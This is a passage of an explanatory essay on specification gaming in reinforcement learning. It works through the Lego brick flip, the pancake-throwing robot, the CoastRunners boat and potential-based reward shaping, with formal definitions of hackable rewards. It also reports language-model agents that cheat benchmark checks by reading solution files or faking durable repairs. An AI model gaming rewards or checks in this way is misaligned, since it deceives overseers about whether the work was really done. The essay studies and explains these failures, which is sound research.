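The team ran six training sessions of 50 attempts each and report that finding a good solution took fewer than 100 attempts. According to Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell, the robot had learned after 50 attempts to hold its arm stiff to throw the pancake, then let it become compliant, or yielding, for the catch. The pan bounced up and down as the pancake landed, which kept the pancake from bouncing out.

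Nobody had planned the soft catch. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) calls it a remarkable finding because it was useful but the reward did not directly encode it. In fact, the program computed the reward while the pancake was still above the pan, so on a literal reading of the formula, nothing the arm did afterwards could affect the return. Kormushev and colleagues credit the learning algorithm with the soft catch but don't explain how the reward could have favoured it. A pancake that bounced would fall past the set height a second time, and perhaps the program used the later reading. The arm may also have started to soften before the measurement, or the soft catch may have come along with other changes that improved the throw.

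With the soft catch, the pancake turned over and stayed in the pan as intended, so the catch was not specification gaming, however it came about. The Unity robot's throw was also unplanned, but it left the pancake on the floor.

### How far to trust a hobby project

The developer's write-up is the only first-hand account of the Unity robot. It is good evidence only that a reward for each frame before the pancake hit the floor once produced a policy that threw the pancake. The developer wrote the reward and watched the result, had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure, and pointed readers to the project's code on GitHub. The behaviour is also what one would expect from a reward that adds up frame by frame.

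The pancake example is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. The developer doesn't report the size of the reward, the length of an episode, the amount of training or the number of times the arm learned to throw. The same algorithm can give different results from different random starting values, so the throw could have been the usual result or an unlucky one. The developer's explanation that the arm had got stuck is also an untested guess.

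The write-up also didn't go through anything like academic peer review. According to Unity's *Introducing the winners of the first ML-Agents challenge*, the company opened a competition for such projects in December 2017, and its machine learning team chose the winners by vote. One winner was a pancake robot, quite possibly this one. The vote suggests experienced people found the project impressive, but it doesn't mean anyone repeated the training. The write-up is also meant to entertain. It keeps a running score between the developer and the robot, and goes on to describe a second robot that delivers butter.

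*Specification Gaming Examples* lists the author of the pancake case as "Unity, 2018", in the same format it uses for published research, so a reader could easily assume the throw was a result from a company's laboratory.

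## Were the flip and the throw the highest-scoring behaviours?

Neither behaviour earned the highest return available. Keeping the pancake in the pan until time ran out would have earned more than throwing it, and stacking the bricks reliably would have earned about three times as much as flipping the red one. Each policy had most likely settled into a local optimum, where small changes to the behaviour lower the score even though a quite different behaviour would score higher. The flip and the throw are therefore slightly awkward examples of specification gaming, a phrase that suggests the algorithm found a better way to score than the one the designer intended.

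### The throw and the full session

The pancake robot earned the same small reward for every frame before the pancake hit the floor. Sessions ended even if the pancake never fell, since the developer reports that the repaired policy kept it in the pan until the end of the session. The most any policy could earn was therefore the reward for every frame of a full session, which an arm would get by keeping the pancake in the pan throughout. A throw could match that total only if the pancake stayed off the floor for the rest of the session.

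Suppose a session lasts 10 seconds at 50 frames per second, with the pan 1 m above the floor. Keeping the pancake in the pan earns 500 frames of reward. A throw straight up at 5 m/s earns about 60. To stay in the air for all 10 seconds, the pancake would have to leave the pan at about 49 m/s and rise about 120 m.

The developer says the system got stuck in a "local minimum". That term is usually used when an algorithm is reducing an error. Here the algorithm is trying to raise a return, so it means a local optimum. The flight times show how the arm could get stuck. It earns about 51 frames if it throws at 4 m/s instead of 5, about 35 at 2 m/s, and about 23 if the pancake slides off the edge. Until the arm can balance or catch the pancake, the return falls with each step from throwing towards holding still.

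### Adding up the Lego rewards

The Lego arm received a reward of 0.25 at each step when the red brick passed the height test for a grasp, and 1 at each step when the bricks were stacked. Popov and colleagues don't report the return of the agent that flipped the brick, so the timings below are illustrative and leave out the smaller rewards for reaching and closeness.

If the arm flips the brick at step 20 of 150, it collects the grasping reward for the remaining 130 steps:

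130 × 0.25 = 32.5

If it grasps the brick at step 20 and completes the stack at step 50, it earns

30 × 0.25 + 100 × 1 = 7.5 + 100 = 107.5

Even a slow stack outscores the flip, because the arm gets as much reward per step for a brick in its gripper as for an upside-down one. An arm that grasps at step 20 and finishes the stack at step 140 still scores 7.5 more than the flip. With the closeness term included, an arm could also outscore the flip without stacking, by holding the brick just short of its place on the blue one. It would get nearly 0.5 per step, or close to 65 over the same 130 steps.

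The comparison depends on the stacking reward being available. Popov and colleagues also trained agents on grasping alone, with a reward of 1 for each step the brick was more than 3 cm up. Under that reward and the wrong reference point, a flip at step 20 would earn 130, the same as a real lift at that step, and a quicker flip would earn more. They mention the flip while discussing the reward for the full task, so the stacking reward was probably available, but they don't describe the run.

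### When flipping is the safer choice

Stacking is riskier than flipping. An upside-down brick lies still and keeps earning, whereas an arm that carries a brick to the blue one may drop it or knock both bricks away. Suppose that a failed attempt at step 50 leaves the arm with no reward for the rest of the episode, and let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds. The expected return from trying to stack is then

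7.5 + 100 *p*

The flip earns 32.5 without the risk, so it has the higher return whenever stacking succeeds less than about 25% of the time (*p* < 0.25).

That figure depends on the size of the rewards, not on when the attempt happens. Both arms earn the same until the attempt. Afterwards, one gets 0.25 per step for certain and the other gets 1 per step with probability *p*, so the break-even probability is 0.25 divided by 1, or 25%. Halving the grasping reward would lower it to 12.5%, but would also halve the reward that teaches the arm to pick up the brick.

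If the arm can recover from a failure, stacking is worth trying at a lower success rate. Suppose a failed attempt uses up only 20 steps, after which the arm has the brick in its gripper again and holds it to the end. Trying to stack then earns 7.5 + 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 32.5 when stacking succeeds more than 6.25% of the time.

An arm that has never stacked anything is below either threshold, so early in training the flip is the better of the behaviours it can perform. The finished policies of Popov and colleagues stacked the bricks in 95.5% of trials. At that rate, with the same reward and timings, trying to stack earns about 103, far more than the flip.

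### Holding the brick instead of stacking it

Another agent held the brick and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a gap between rewards, since the agent would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. They don't say how long the gap was or what caused it.

Suppose the gap runs from step 50 to step 60 and the arm earns nothing during it. An arm that stacks reliably still earns 7.5 + 90 = 97.5, three times the 32.5 from holding the brick to the end. Under the harsh assumption that a failure forfeits all later reward, the break-even success rate rises only from 25% to about 28%, so the gap hardly matters when judged by total return.

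It matters much more during learning. Each step in the gap immediately reduces the total reward by 0.25, and the arm gets the reward on the far side only if it crosses completely. An arm that lowers the brick for five steps and then lifts it again finishes with 1.25 less than an arm that never lowered it. If an algorithm has collected many of these partial attempts and few or no complete ones, its data favours keeping the brick where it is.

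The brick was in the gripper, so the grasping reward measured what its designers intended. Moving the reference point would not have helped this agent. It needed a reward that didn't drop as the agent moved from one stage to the next.

### Potential-based shaping

The flip and the hold both get their reward from a bonus that the arm collects at every step, even though the situation isn't changing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out a form of shaping that removes this repeated reward. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form.

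*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a slide presentation of their work, illustrates one such bug with a bicycle travelling to a goal. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 from every round trip and can do better by circling than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had encountered this problem in 1998. Their simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

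The remedy is to assign every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to base the shaping reward on how the potential changes. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the shaping reward is

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, *γ* is 1 and the shaping reward is simply the rise or fall in potential. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* puts the contrast, direct shaping gives the current value of Φ, while potential-based shaping gives a return for improvement in it. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each place nearer the goal, a move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and the round trip costs 2, as it did before any shaping.

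Over an episode of *T* steps without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + (Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T₋₁)) = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the policy can't influence it.

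Ng and colleagues' theorem follows from the same cancellation. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the best return obtainable after taking action *a* in state *s*. Klassen's slides show that potential-based shaping changes this value to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Because Φ(*s*) doesn't depend on the action, the best actions in each state stay the same, and the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the intuition for the undiscounted case as a rule that shaping rewards around any loop must sum to zero. The slides add that a generalised version of this rule is sufficient and necessary for leaving the optimal policies unchanged.

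For the Lego task, let the potential Φ be 0.25 when the brick passes the height test, still measured from the wrong reference point, and zero otherwise. When the arm flips the brick at step 20, it earns 0.25 once. The potential then stays constant, so the arm earns nothing more until the episode ends, when the potential returns to zero and the arm loses the 0.25. The flip therefore earns a total of 0 instead of 32.5.

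| What the arm does | Grasping bonus at every step | Potential-based bonus | Stacking reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the brick at step 20 | 32.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps at step 20 and holds on | 32.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps at step 20, tries to stack at step 50, succeeds 20% of the time | 27.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Grasps at step 20, stacks at step 50 every time | 107.5 | 100 | 100 |

Reliable stacking scores highest in every column. In this example, therefore, the ordinary bonus didn't displace the best policy, but it did rank the flip above an arm that sometimes stacked. Potential-based shaping corrects that too. Klassen points out that the subtraction works for any policy, including poor ones, so the whole ranking stays as it was under the stacking reward alone.

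### Where learning can still go wrong

The theorem is about which policies score best, but an algorithm still has to find them. Under the potential-based bonus, the arm gains 0.25 when it flips the brick and loses it 130 steps later. Until the algorithm learns to connect the loss to the flip, it overvalues flipping, and the arm may spend much of its training turning bricks over and learning little about grasping.

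Once the algorithm has made the connection, flipping the brick, holding it and leaving it alone are all worth nothing. Until the arm can stack, the rewards therefore don't lastingly favour a proper grip over a flip. Potential-based shaping ranks policies exactly as the stacking reward alone does, and under that reward alone, Popov and colleagues' agents learned nothing when episodes started with both bricks on the table. Any help from shaping must come from the timing of the intermediate rewards.

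Whether that timing helps depends on the potential. Klassen observes that the ideal potential of a state would be the best return obtainable from it. This would make learning easy, so he suggests trying to approximate it. In one example, an agent must collect numbered flags in order on its way to a goal. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, so it rises towards zero with each flag collected. A potential that rises when the arm grasps the brick applies the same idea to stacking.

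With the wrong reference point, though, the potential rises when the brick turns upside down. It should fall, because the best return obtainable from that state is probably lower than at the start, now that the arm has to turn the brick back before it can stack it properly. Ng and colleagues' form limits how much such a mistake affects the final ranking, but the designer still has to measure the brick's height at a sensible point.

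### A formal definition of a hackable reward

The row for the arm that succeeds 20% of the time also shows that a reward can be open to gaming even when its best policy is the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition that covers this. Write *J*_true(*π*) for the expected return of a policy *π* under the reward the designer really cares about, and *J*_proxy(*π*) for its expected return under the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies *π* and *π*′ such that

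*J*_true(*π*) < *J*_true(*π*′) and *J*_proxy(*π*) > *J*_proxy(*π*′)

If the stacking reward alone is the true reward, the arm that flips the brick (*π*) has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 32.5. The arm that stacks it 20% of the time (*π*′) has a true return of 20 and a proxy return of 27.5. The rewards are hackable because an algorithm that moved from occasional stacking to flipping would gain 5 in proxy return while its true return fell from 20 to 0.

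Neither arm in this pair is optimal, and the definition doesn't require either to be. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search that tends to increase proxy reward, whether or not it reaches the maximum. They note that several well-known cases of reward hacking did not earn the highest possible proxy reward, since reinforcement learning often settles on a lower-scoring behaviour. Scores can also jump unexpectedly. They cite the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, for which a better-optimised algorithm found a cartwheeling movement that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

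The standard for being unhackable is very strict, so calling a pair of rewards hackable conveys less than it might seem to. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Potential-based shaping meets the standard because it preserves the ranking, but almost any other handwritten proxy will not. The result also depends heavily on which policies are in the set. If the Lego arm could only flip the brick or stack it reliably, both rewards would rank the same behaviour higher and would not be hackable. Adding the arm that succeeds 20% of the time makes them hackable.

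### The boat that scored more by not finishing

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the unintended behaviour did outscore the intended one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

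Later accounts change some details. Krakovna and colleagues' DeepMind post (2020) calls the points a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That suggests there was also a reward for finishing, whereas OpenAI describes only the score. If the score was the only reward, making the points potential-based would have stopped the circling but left the agent with no reason to finish. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoastRunners as an Atari game and associates it with the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard platform for such games, but OpenAI trained the agent with its own software, Universe. The paper also makes the useful point that the reward alone doesn't explain the failure in the lagoon. Giving points for items along a route is a reasonable way to encourage an agent to follow it, unless the items reappear.

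The pancake developer's second robot, which had to carry butter to a plate, is a similar case. It earned 2 points for reaching the plate, which ended the session, and a small amount per frame for being close. The developer had set the reward for closeness too high, so the robot stopped just short of the plate to keep collecting it, as a more skilled robot would also have done. If waiting earned a net 0.05 per frame, it would overtake the 2 points for delivery after 40 frames.

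Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that separates the boat from the bricks. They compare the policy that is optimal under the proxy with a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition out as

*J*_true(*π*\*_proxy) < *J*_true(*π*_base)

where *π*\*_proxy is the optimal policy under the proxy, and calls this less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes rewards that nobody would sensibly have chosen. With human racers as the base, the boat's score is hackable, because the best-scoring policy never finishes. The Lego reward is not hackable if the base is the arm that stacks 20% of the time, because the best policy under the proxy stacks every time.

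### Is a local optimum only failed training?

To Irpan, "reward hacking" implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. Irpan considers such solutions much rarer than poor local optima, which come from exploring too little or too much. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list of cases, likewise uses its term only for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The flip and the throw were suboptimal, so neither term would seem to apply, and one could say that the training failed and the reward had little to do with it.

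But both cases are on the list, and Irpan includes the flip among the failures of reward design because the policy received reward for flipping a block and so kept flipping blocks. That is a good answer to the objection, since being a local optimum explains only why the arm didn't go on to something better. The arm took up flipping in the first place because each flip brought in reward that an untouched brick did not.

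In another of Irpan's examples, training failed even though the reward did not favour the learned behaviour over the intended one. In a task called Reacher, a two-part arm has to move its tip to a target, and its reward depends mainly on the distance between them. In one run, the network's initial outputs pushed every joint as hard as possible. The arm began to spin and never stopped, because slowing it down would have taken several well-chosen exploratory actions in a row. The reward formula had no error to fix, whereas correcting the reference point removes the flip's reward, and the pancake developer's extra term made a frame of flight worth less than a frame in the pan.

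Irpan also describes a case that falls in between, a Half-Cheetah that was rewarded for speed and ended up moving along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forwards, which was better than standing still, then found that a backflip earned a little more, and then found it easier to travel upside down than to get up. The reward encouraged each step, and the robot did move forwards, though its designers wanted it to run. Irpan classes this as a local optimum, but someone who cared about the gait could just as reasonably call it gaming.

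The objection is more useful for choosing a remedy. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, as Popov and colleagues did, can get a policy out of a local optimum without changing the reward formula. This would not have worked for the boat in CoastRunners, because an agent that explored more thoroughly would only have found the lagoon sooner.

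## Why does comparing proxy with outcome settle these two cases so easily?

The comparison is easy because anyone can check both the proxy and the outcome directly. The proxy is a short formula that always gives the same answer for the same object state. The intended outcome is an arrangement of objects (red brick on blue brick, or pancake in pan), and anyone can see at the end of the attempt that it is missing. The designers had said which arrangement they wanted, and neither robot produced anything else they could have used. Nobody has to decide what the robot was trying to do. The verdict is harder to reach in several cases outside manipulation, where one of these conditions fails.

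### Four behaviours in one table

A behaviour can satisfy the proxy, achieve the outcome, do both, or do neither. For the Lego arm, the proxy in this table is the height test for the grasping bonus, and the outcome is a red brick on a blue one. For the pancake arm, the proxy is the number of frames before the pancake hits the floor, and the outcome is a pancake that stays in the pan.

| | Outcome achieved | Outcome not achieved |
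|---|---|---|
| Proxy satisfied | A proper stack | The flip and the throw |
| Proxy not satisfied | A proper stack, under too high a threshold | A brick dropped back onto the table |

If the blue brick is 4 cm tall, the bottom face of a red brick stacked on it is 4 cm above the table and passes the 3 cm test. With a threshold of 5 cm, the same stack would fail because of a fault in the reward. If the arm drops the red brick and it lands upright on the table, its bottom face is at zero, so the attempt is an ordinary failure.

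The throw fits its cell less neatly than the flip because a count of frames has no threshold for success. The throw satisfies the proxy only in that it raised the count, which the developer expected to happen only if the arm got better at keeping the pancake in the pan.

An agent's place in the table also depends on which outcome is used. Another of the Lego agents gripped the brick but never stacked it. That agent belongs in the same cell as the flip if the outcome is a finished stack, but it did what the designers wanted at that stage if the outcome is a brick in the gripper, which the bonus was supposed to encourage. The flip stays in the same cell either way, since an upside-down brick on the table is neither gripped nor stacked.

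### Checking the reward and the outcome

Anyone who knows the position of the brick and the reference point can calculate the reward for the flip without making a judgment, though outsiders rely on Irpan for the reference point. A reward consisting of one person's ratings would be harder to check, because that person might rate the same attempt differently a week later.

The outcome is just as easy to check, because anyone can see without training that the red brick is still on the table. Outcomes on a computer screen can be less obvious. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) concerns programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. An expert rechecked 30 attempts that an existing benchmark counted as successes and found that 8 were false positives. In one, the agent had to find the item on a page with a desktop screenshot, but it chose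 one with a mobile screenshot. The annotator who passed that attempt looked at the right evidence but missed this detail.

A stack is also either there or not there when the 7.5 seconds run out. When a goal can be met to different degrees, someone has to decide how bad a result must be before it counts as gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this problem in *Correlated Proxies*. A language model that starts to produce nonsense when trained on a learned reward has clearly hacked the reward, but they doubt that outputs which are "mediocre but not obviously bad" should count. They conclude that a definition needs a threshold of true reward, and they set it using the performance of a base policy. In their traffic example, the true reward is minus the total commuting time of all vehicles. No particular commuting time marks success, so whether a policy counts as gaming depends on which drivers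 it is compared with. The flip can be judged without such a baseline because it produces no stack at all.

These two cases are also easy to settle because the observer doesn't have to wait to judge the outcome. A flipped brick will not later turn into a stack, and a pancake on the floor will not return to the pan. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults, agents can cheat by producing a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix, and the two may look alike just after the repair.

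### What the designers wanted

Popov and colleagues described the task as picking up one brick and stacking it on another, and the pancake developer wanted the pancake to stay in the pan. Because both aims are written down, nobody has to infer them from the reward. That inference would be circular, since the reward itself is in question. The verdict still depends on the aim, and throwing the pancake out of the pan stopped being a failure once the developer wanted it on a plate.

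Designers often leave more unsaid. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes text games for testing language-model agents. The instructions tell the agent to follow the rules of the game but don't specify how it may use the surrounding file system, where some files contain solutions or the opponent's instructions. An agent that opens one of these files breaks no instruction, although most people would call this cheating. The paper describes this as a grey area, left in deliberately because real instructions are ambiguous too.

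Even when the aim is stated, people may disagree about an unintended behaviour that has some value of its own. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Batra and others with a simulated humanoid. Normally the robot's task is to walk forward as fast as possible, and the attempt ends if its torso drops too low. The researchers removed that rule and searched for as many different gaits as they could find, sorting them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that zero contact was impossible, but the robot fell over and propelled itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, its feet barely touching the ground. This gait is useless to somebody who needs a walking robot, but it was a discovery for researchers collecting unusual gaits.

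Neither manipulation robot's designer gets this kind of consolation. An upside-down brick only makes stacking harder, and a pancake across the room is useless when the goal was to have it in the pan.

The comparison is also easy because the designers wanted an end state and had no fixed idea of the route. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players, rewarded for finding or evading the other team, that exploited the physics engine. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" on them to reach the hiders' shelter, and hiders pushed ramps out through the walls of the playing area. These strategies succeed if the intended outcome is only to find or evade the other team, but the designers had hoped for strategies that a human player might try. Calling the surfing a hack therefore requires judging the route, and people agree less about routes than about outcomes. *The Art of Building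 Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares automatic judgements with human ones, using a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. In all three of its settings, agreement was lower for how the agent worked than for what it achieved, which the paper attributes to the greater subjectivity of judging a process.

### Leaving intentions out

The test does not depend on what the policy wanted or understood. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that when a flawed reward has reinforced a behaviour in training, whether that behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward, assuming there is one. Dharna and colleagues similarly write about game-playing agents that "did not know" their behaviour was undesirable. The Lego arm's policy is a network that turns observations into joint speeds, and the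 test would give the same verdict on the flip whether or not anything in that network represented the designers' purpose.

Researchers who study language-model agents often want to judge an agent's purpose. *Incident-Arena* gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.3 and above cover a broad range of undesirable behaviour, such as looking for solution files, and much of it has no effect on the result. At 0.85 and above, the agent has typically devised a strategy to pass the checks rather than make the intended repair. A "successful exploit" is an attempt that scores at least 0.85 and also receives the reward. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, assigns the scores using written rubrics, and the paper compares its judgements with those of other models and human reviewers.

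That effort can reveal failed attempts to cheat, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails can still get a high suspicion score. The two-by-two table misses these attempts. It puts a Lego arm that nearly flips the brick but lets it fall back upright in the same cell as an arm that drops the brick while trying to lift it. Few people would mind losing this distinction for a policy that moves bricks.

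### Writing "red brick on blue brick" as a condition

The proxy uses the height of one face of one brick. Measuring the outcome takes more numbers, but they can all be computed from the positions and orientations that the simulator already stores. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the missing requirements are that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue brick.

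To write this as a formula, let *p* be the centre of the red brick's bottom face and *q* the centre of the blue brick's top face, with *d* = *p* − *q* for the displacement between them. Let *u* be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the bottom of the red brick to its top, and *v* the same for the blue brick. The red brick is on the blue one if all three of these hold:

- upright: *u* · *v* > 0.99
- aligned: |*d* − (*d* · *v*)*v*| < 0.5 cm
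- at the right height: |*d* · *v*| < 0.2 cm

The product *u* · *v* is 1 when the bricks point the same way and −1 when one is upside down relative to the other, so the first line allows a tilt of about 8 degrees. The product *d* · *v* is the gap between the two faces along the blue brick's upward direction. The second line removes that part of the displacement and limits the sideways offset that remains. The tolerances are only examples.

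Suppose both bricks are plain boxes 4 cm tall and 5 cm wide, and the blue one sits level, so its top face is 4 cm above the table.

| Red brick | Height of its bottom face | Upright? | Aligned? | At the right height? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, on the table | 4 cm | No | No | Yes |
| Upside down on the blue brick | 8 cm | No | Yes | No |
| Held level beside the blue brick | 4 cm | Yes | No | Yes |
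| Held level above the blue brick | 7 cm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stacked | 4 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flipped brick's bottom face is at the same height as it would be in a finished stack, so repairing the reward to require exactly 4 cm would still reward the flip. The other two conditions exclude it.

An oblong brick lying crosswise on the blue one would satisfy the three lines, and so would a brick that the gripper was still holding in place. Rewards for later stacking tasks address the second case. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), the stacking reward requires the upper object to be within 3 cm horizontally of the lower one and within 1 cm of a point 4 cm above it, and a further stage rewards the arm for moving away. *SkillS* (2022) uses the same distances for cubes, requires that the arm is not grasping the upper one, and gives the final reward only if the gripper has also moved away.

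Popov and colleagues also wrote a stacking test, which is looser than the three lines above. It checks whether a point near the centre of the red brick is close to where it would be in a finished stack. The program measures the distance along the blue brick's own axes, because the arm can knock the blue brick out of place. The test doesn't check the red brick's orientation. If the bricks were plain boxes, an upside-down red brick on top of the blue one would have its centre at 6 cm, the same as in a proper stack, and would pass. The studs on a Duplo brick would hold it a little higher, so the result would depend on a tolerance that the team doesn't publish. Skalse and colleagues found that simplifying a reward by leaving terms out usually leaves it hackable.

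### Why the designers used a proxy at all

The outcome could be written as a condition on the bricks, so it could also have served as the reward. Popov and colleagues tried this, but when both bricks started on the table, the arm learned nothing from the sparse reward for stacking, because random movements almost never produce a stack.

Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, make the same distinction with an imagined task in which an arm has to open a box and put a block inside. A force sensor in the box would be enough to define the reward, but the arm has to discover a long sequence of correct actions to receive it even once. They add that a shaped reward inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find.

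Dharna and colleagues give two reasons for using a proxy. The true objective can be too sparse to optimise directly, or too difficult to specify precisely. Their example of a sparse objective is winning NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A program can easily detect that a player has done this, but it happens so rarely that agents usually train on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues' example of an objective that is difficult to specify is keeping an appropriately polite tone in conversation.

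In Lego stacking and NetHack, success can be tested directly. It was just too rare for the agent to learn from, so the same test can still be used to judge what the agent learned from the proxy. Politeness has no such test, which is why the designer used a proxy, and it is also why the result is hard to judge. One person might find a reply polite while another finds it servile, and there are no object positions to check.

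The pancake robot doesn't fit this explanation as well, because its outcome wasn't rare. The arm only had to keep the pancake where it was, and the developer's second reward, based on closeness to the pan, was enough to teach this. But the proxy and the outcome both concern where the object is, a useful property that the Lego case shares.

### Did anyone define the outcome before the failure?

A sceptic could object that the comparison looks easy only because someone defined the intended outcome after the failure was known. Krakovna and colleagues published their fuller description of a stack three years after Popov and colleagues reported the flip. A condition written with knowledge of a failure will exclude that failure, and one could condemn almost any odd behaviour by adding a clause against it.

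The objection has little force because the verdict doesn't depend on the added clauses. The test that Popov and colleagues used for stacking has no clause about orientation, and the flipped brick still fails it. The brick's centre is 2 cm above the table instead of 6 cm, and it is off to one side. The plain instruction to stack one brick on the other is enough to judge the result a failure. Krakovna and colleagues observe that judging a result is often easier than specifying it beforehand. A person can see that the flipped brick isn't on the blue one without being able to list every condition that a stack must meet.

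The evidence about the aim is weaker for the pancake, because the only record of what the reward was supposed to do is the developer's write-up, which also reports the throw. But there is little reason to doubt that account, since the long-term plan was a robot that makes pancakes.

The explanation of why the reward failed depends partly on hindsight. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine a range of behaviour and write a reward that tracks their objective within it. While an arm is picking up level bricks, height and grip go together, and a clause about orientation looks unnecessary. The need for that clause became obvious only after the flip. Krakovna has remarked that people shown one loophole tend to think they could have closed it, but that fifty are harder to dismiss. Dharna and colleagues similarly report that experienced developers expect most reward functions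 to have loopholes, though expecting a loophole is different from knowing where it is.

One way to avoid relying on hindsight is to deliberately build in a gap between the proxy and the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a simple cleaning task on a grid, so it can measure exactly how much a remedy reduces the gap. It also makes its shaping reward potential-based so that shaping can't introduce a second gap. An experiment like this shows that the comparison works when both rewards are fixed in advance, but not how often designers would notice a gap they hadn't built in.

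The objection still applies to borderline cases. If the arm had stacked the red brick upside down on the blue one, the original test might have passed it, and whether that was gaming would depend on a clause nobody had yet written.

### A spectrum with no dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues seem to deny that we can judge objectively whether a solution is gaming. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at the undesirable end and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the desirable end, and say "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". If they are right, whether the flip counts as gaming might be only a matter of taste.

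The lack of a sharp line is a problem for cases near the middle, but the flip is a clear case. A train three hours behind schedule is late, even if no one can say exactly how many minutes make a train late. The upside-down stack is closer to the middle. Someone who wants a pile of two bricks could accept it, while someone building a Lego wall would have to take it apart. A slightly crooked stack raises a similar question, and a tolerance settles it only because someone chose to draw the line there.

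Comparing proxy with outcome requires knowing the intended outcome, because nothing in the behaviour itself marks it as a trick. The same kind of learning process produced both the flip and Move 37, and an observer who didn't know the rules of Go or the purpose of the bricks could not tell which was the failure. Once the intended outcome is specified, two people with the same recording will reach the same answer about the flip.

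The spectrum drawn by Krakovna and colleagues also mixes the quality of the specification with the quality of the outcome. Their diagram arranges solutions by how correct the specification is, but a flawed specification can still lead to a good result. Under the Lego reward with the wrong reference point, a reliable stack would have earned more than the flip, so a more successful run could have ended with the bricks stacked as the designers wanted, even though the specification was just as flawed. Judging a behaviour therefore requires looking at the outcome as well as the quality of the reward.

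### When the flip counts as a success

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole is a problem for someone who wants the bricks stacked, but not for an algorithm developer who only wants to see a given objective maximised. Whether the flip is a problem might therefore seem to depend on who is judging it.

The two people would agree about everything in the table, including that the bottom face was above 3 cm and that the red brick was not on the blue one. They disagree about whether that matters. If the algorithm developer insists that a high reward was the only intended outcome, then the proxy and the outcome are the same thing, and no behaviour in that experiment could be gaming. This position is consistent, but Popov and colleagues didn't hold it. They wanted to find out whether this kind of learning could work on a real arm, and they listed the flip among their "unexpected failure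 cases".

The flip is also not a very impressive result from the developer's point of view. It was a local optimum worth about a third of what reliable stacking would have earned, so a benchmark that ranked algorithms by return alone would still have placed it well below a policy that stacked. The boat in CoastRunners is a better example of a policy that does well by return, because its circling scored higher than human players did.

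OpenAI objected to the loophole even though it was using CoastRunners as a benchmark. Dharna and colleagues quote its explanation that it had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games because it assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. A benchmark is usually supposed to measure some ability, such as racing or stacking, and a high score from circling a lagoon is weak evidence of how well an algorithm learns to race. The developer's tolerance for loopholes is therefore reasonable only when the objective has no purpose beyond being maximised.

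## Does the comparison work as well for other position and contact rewards?

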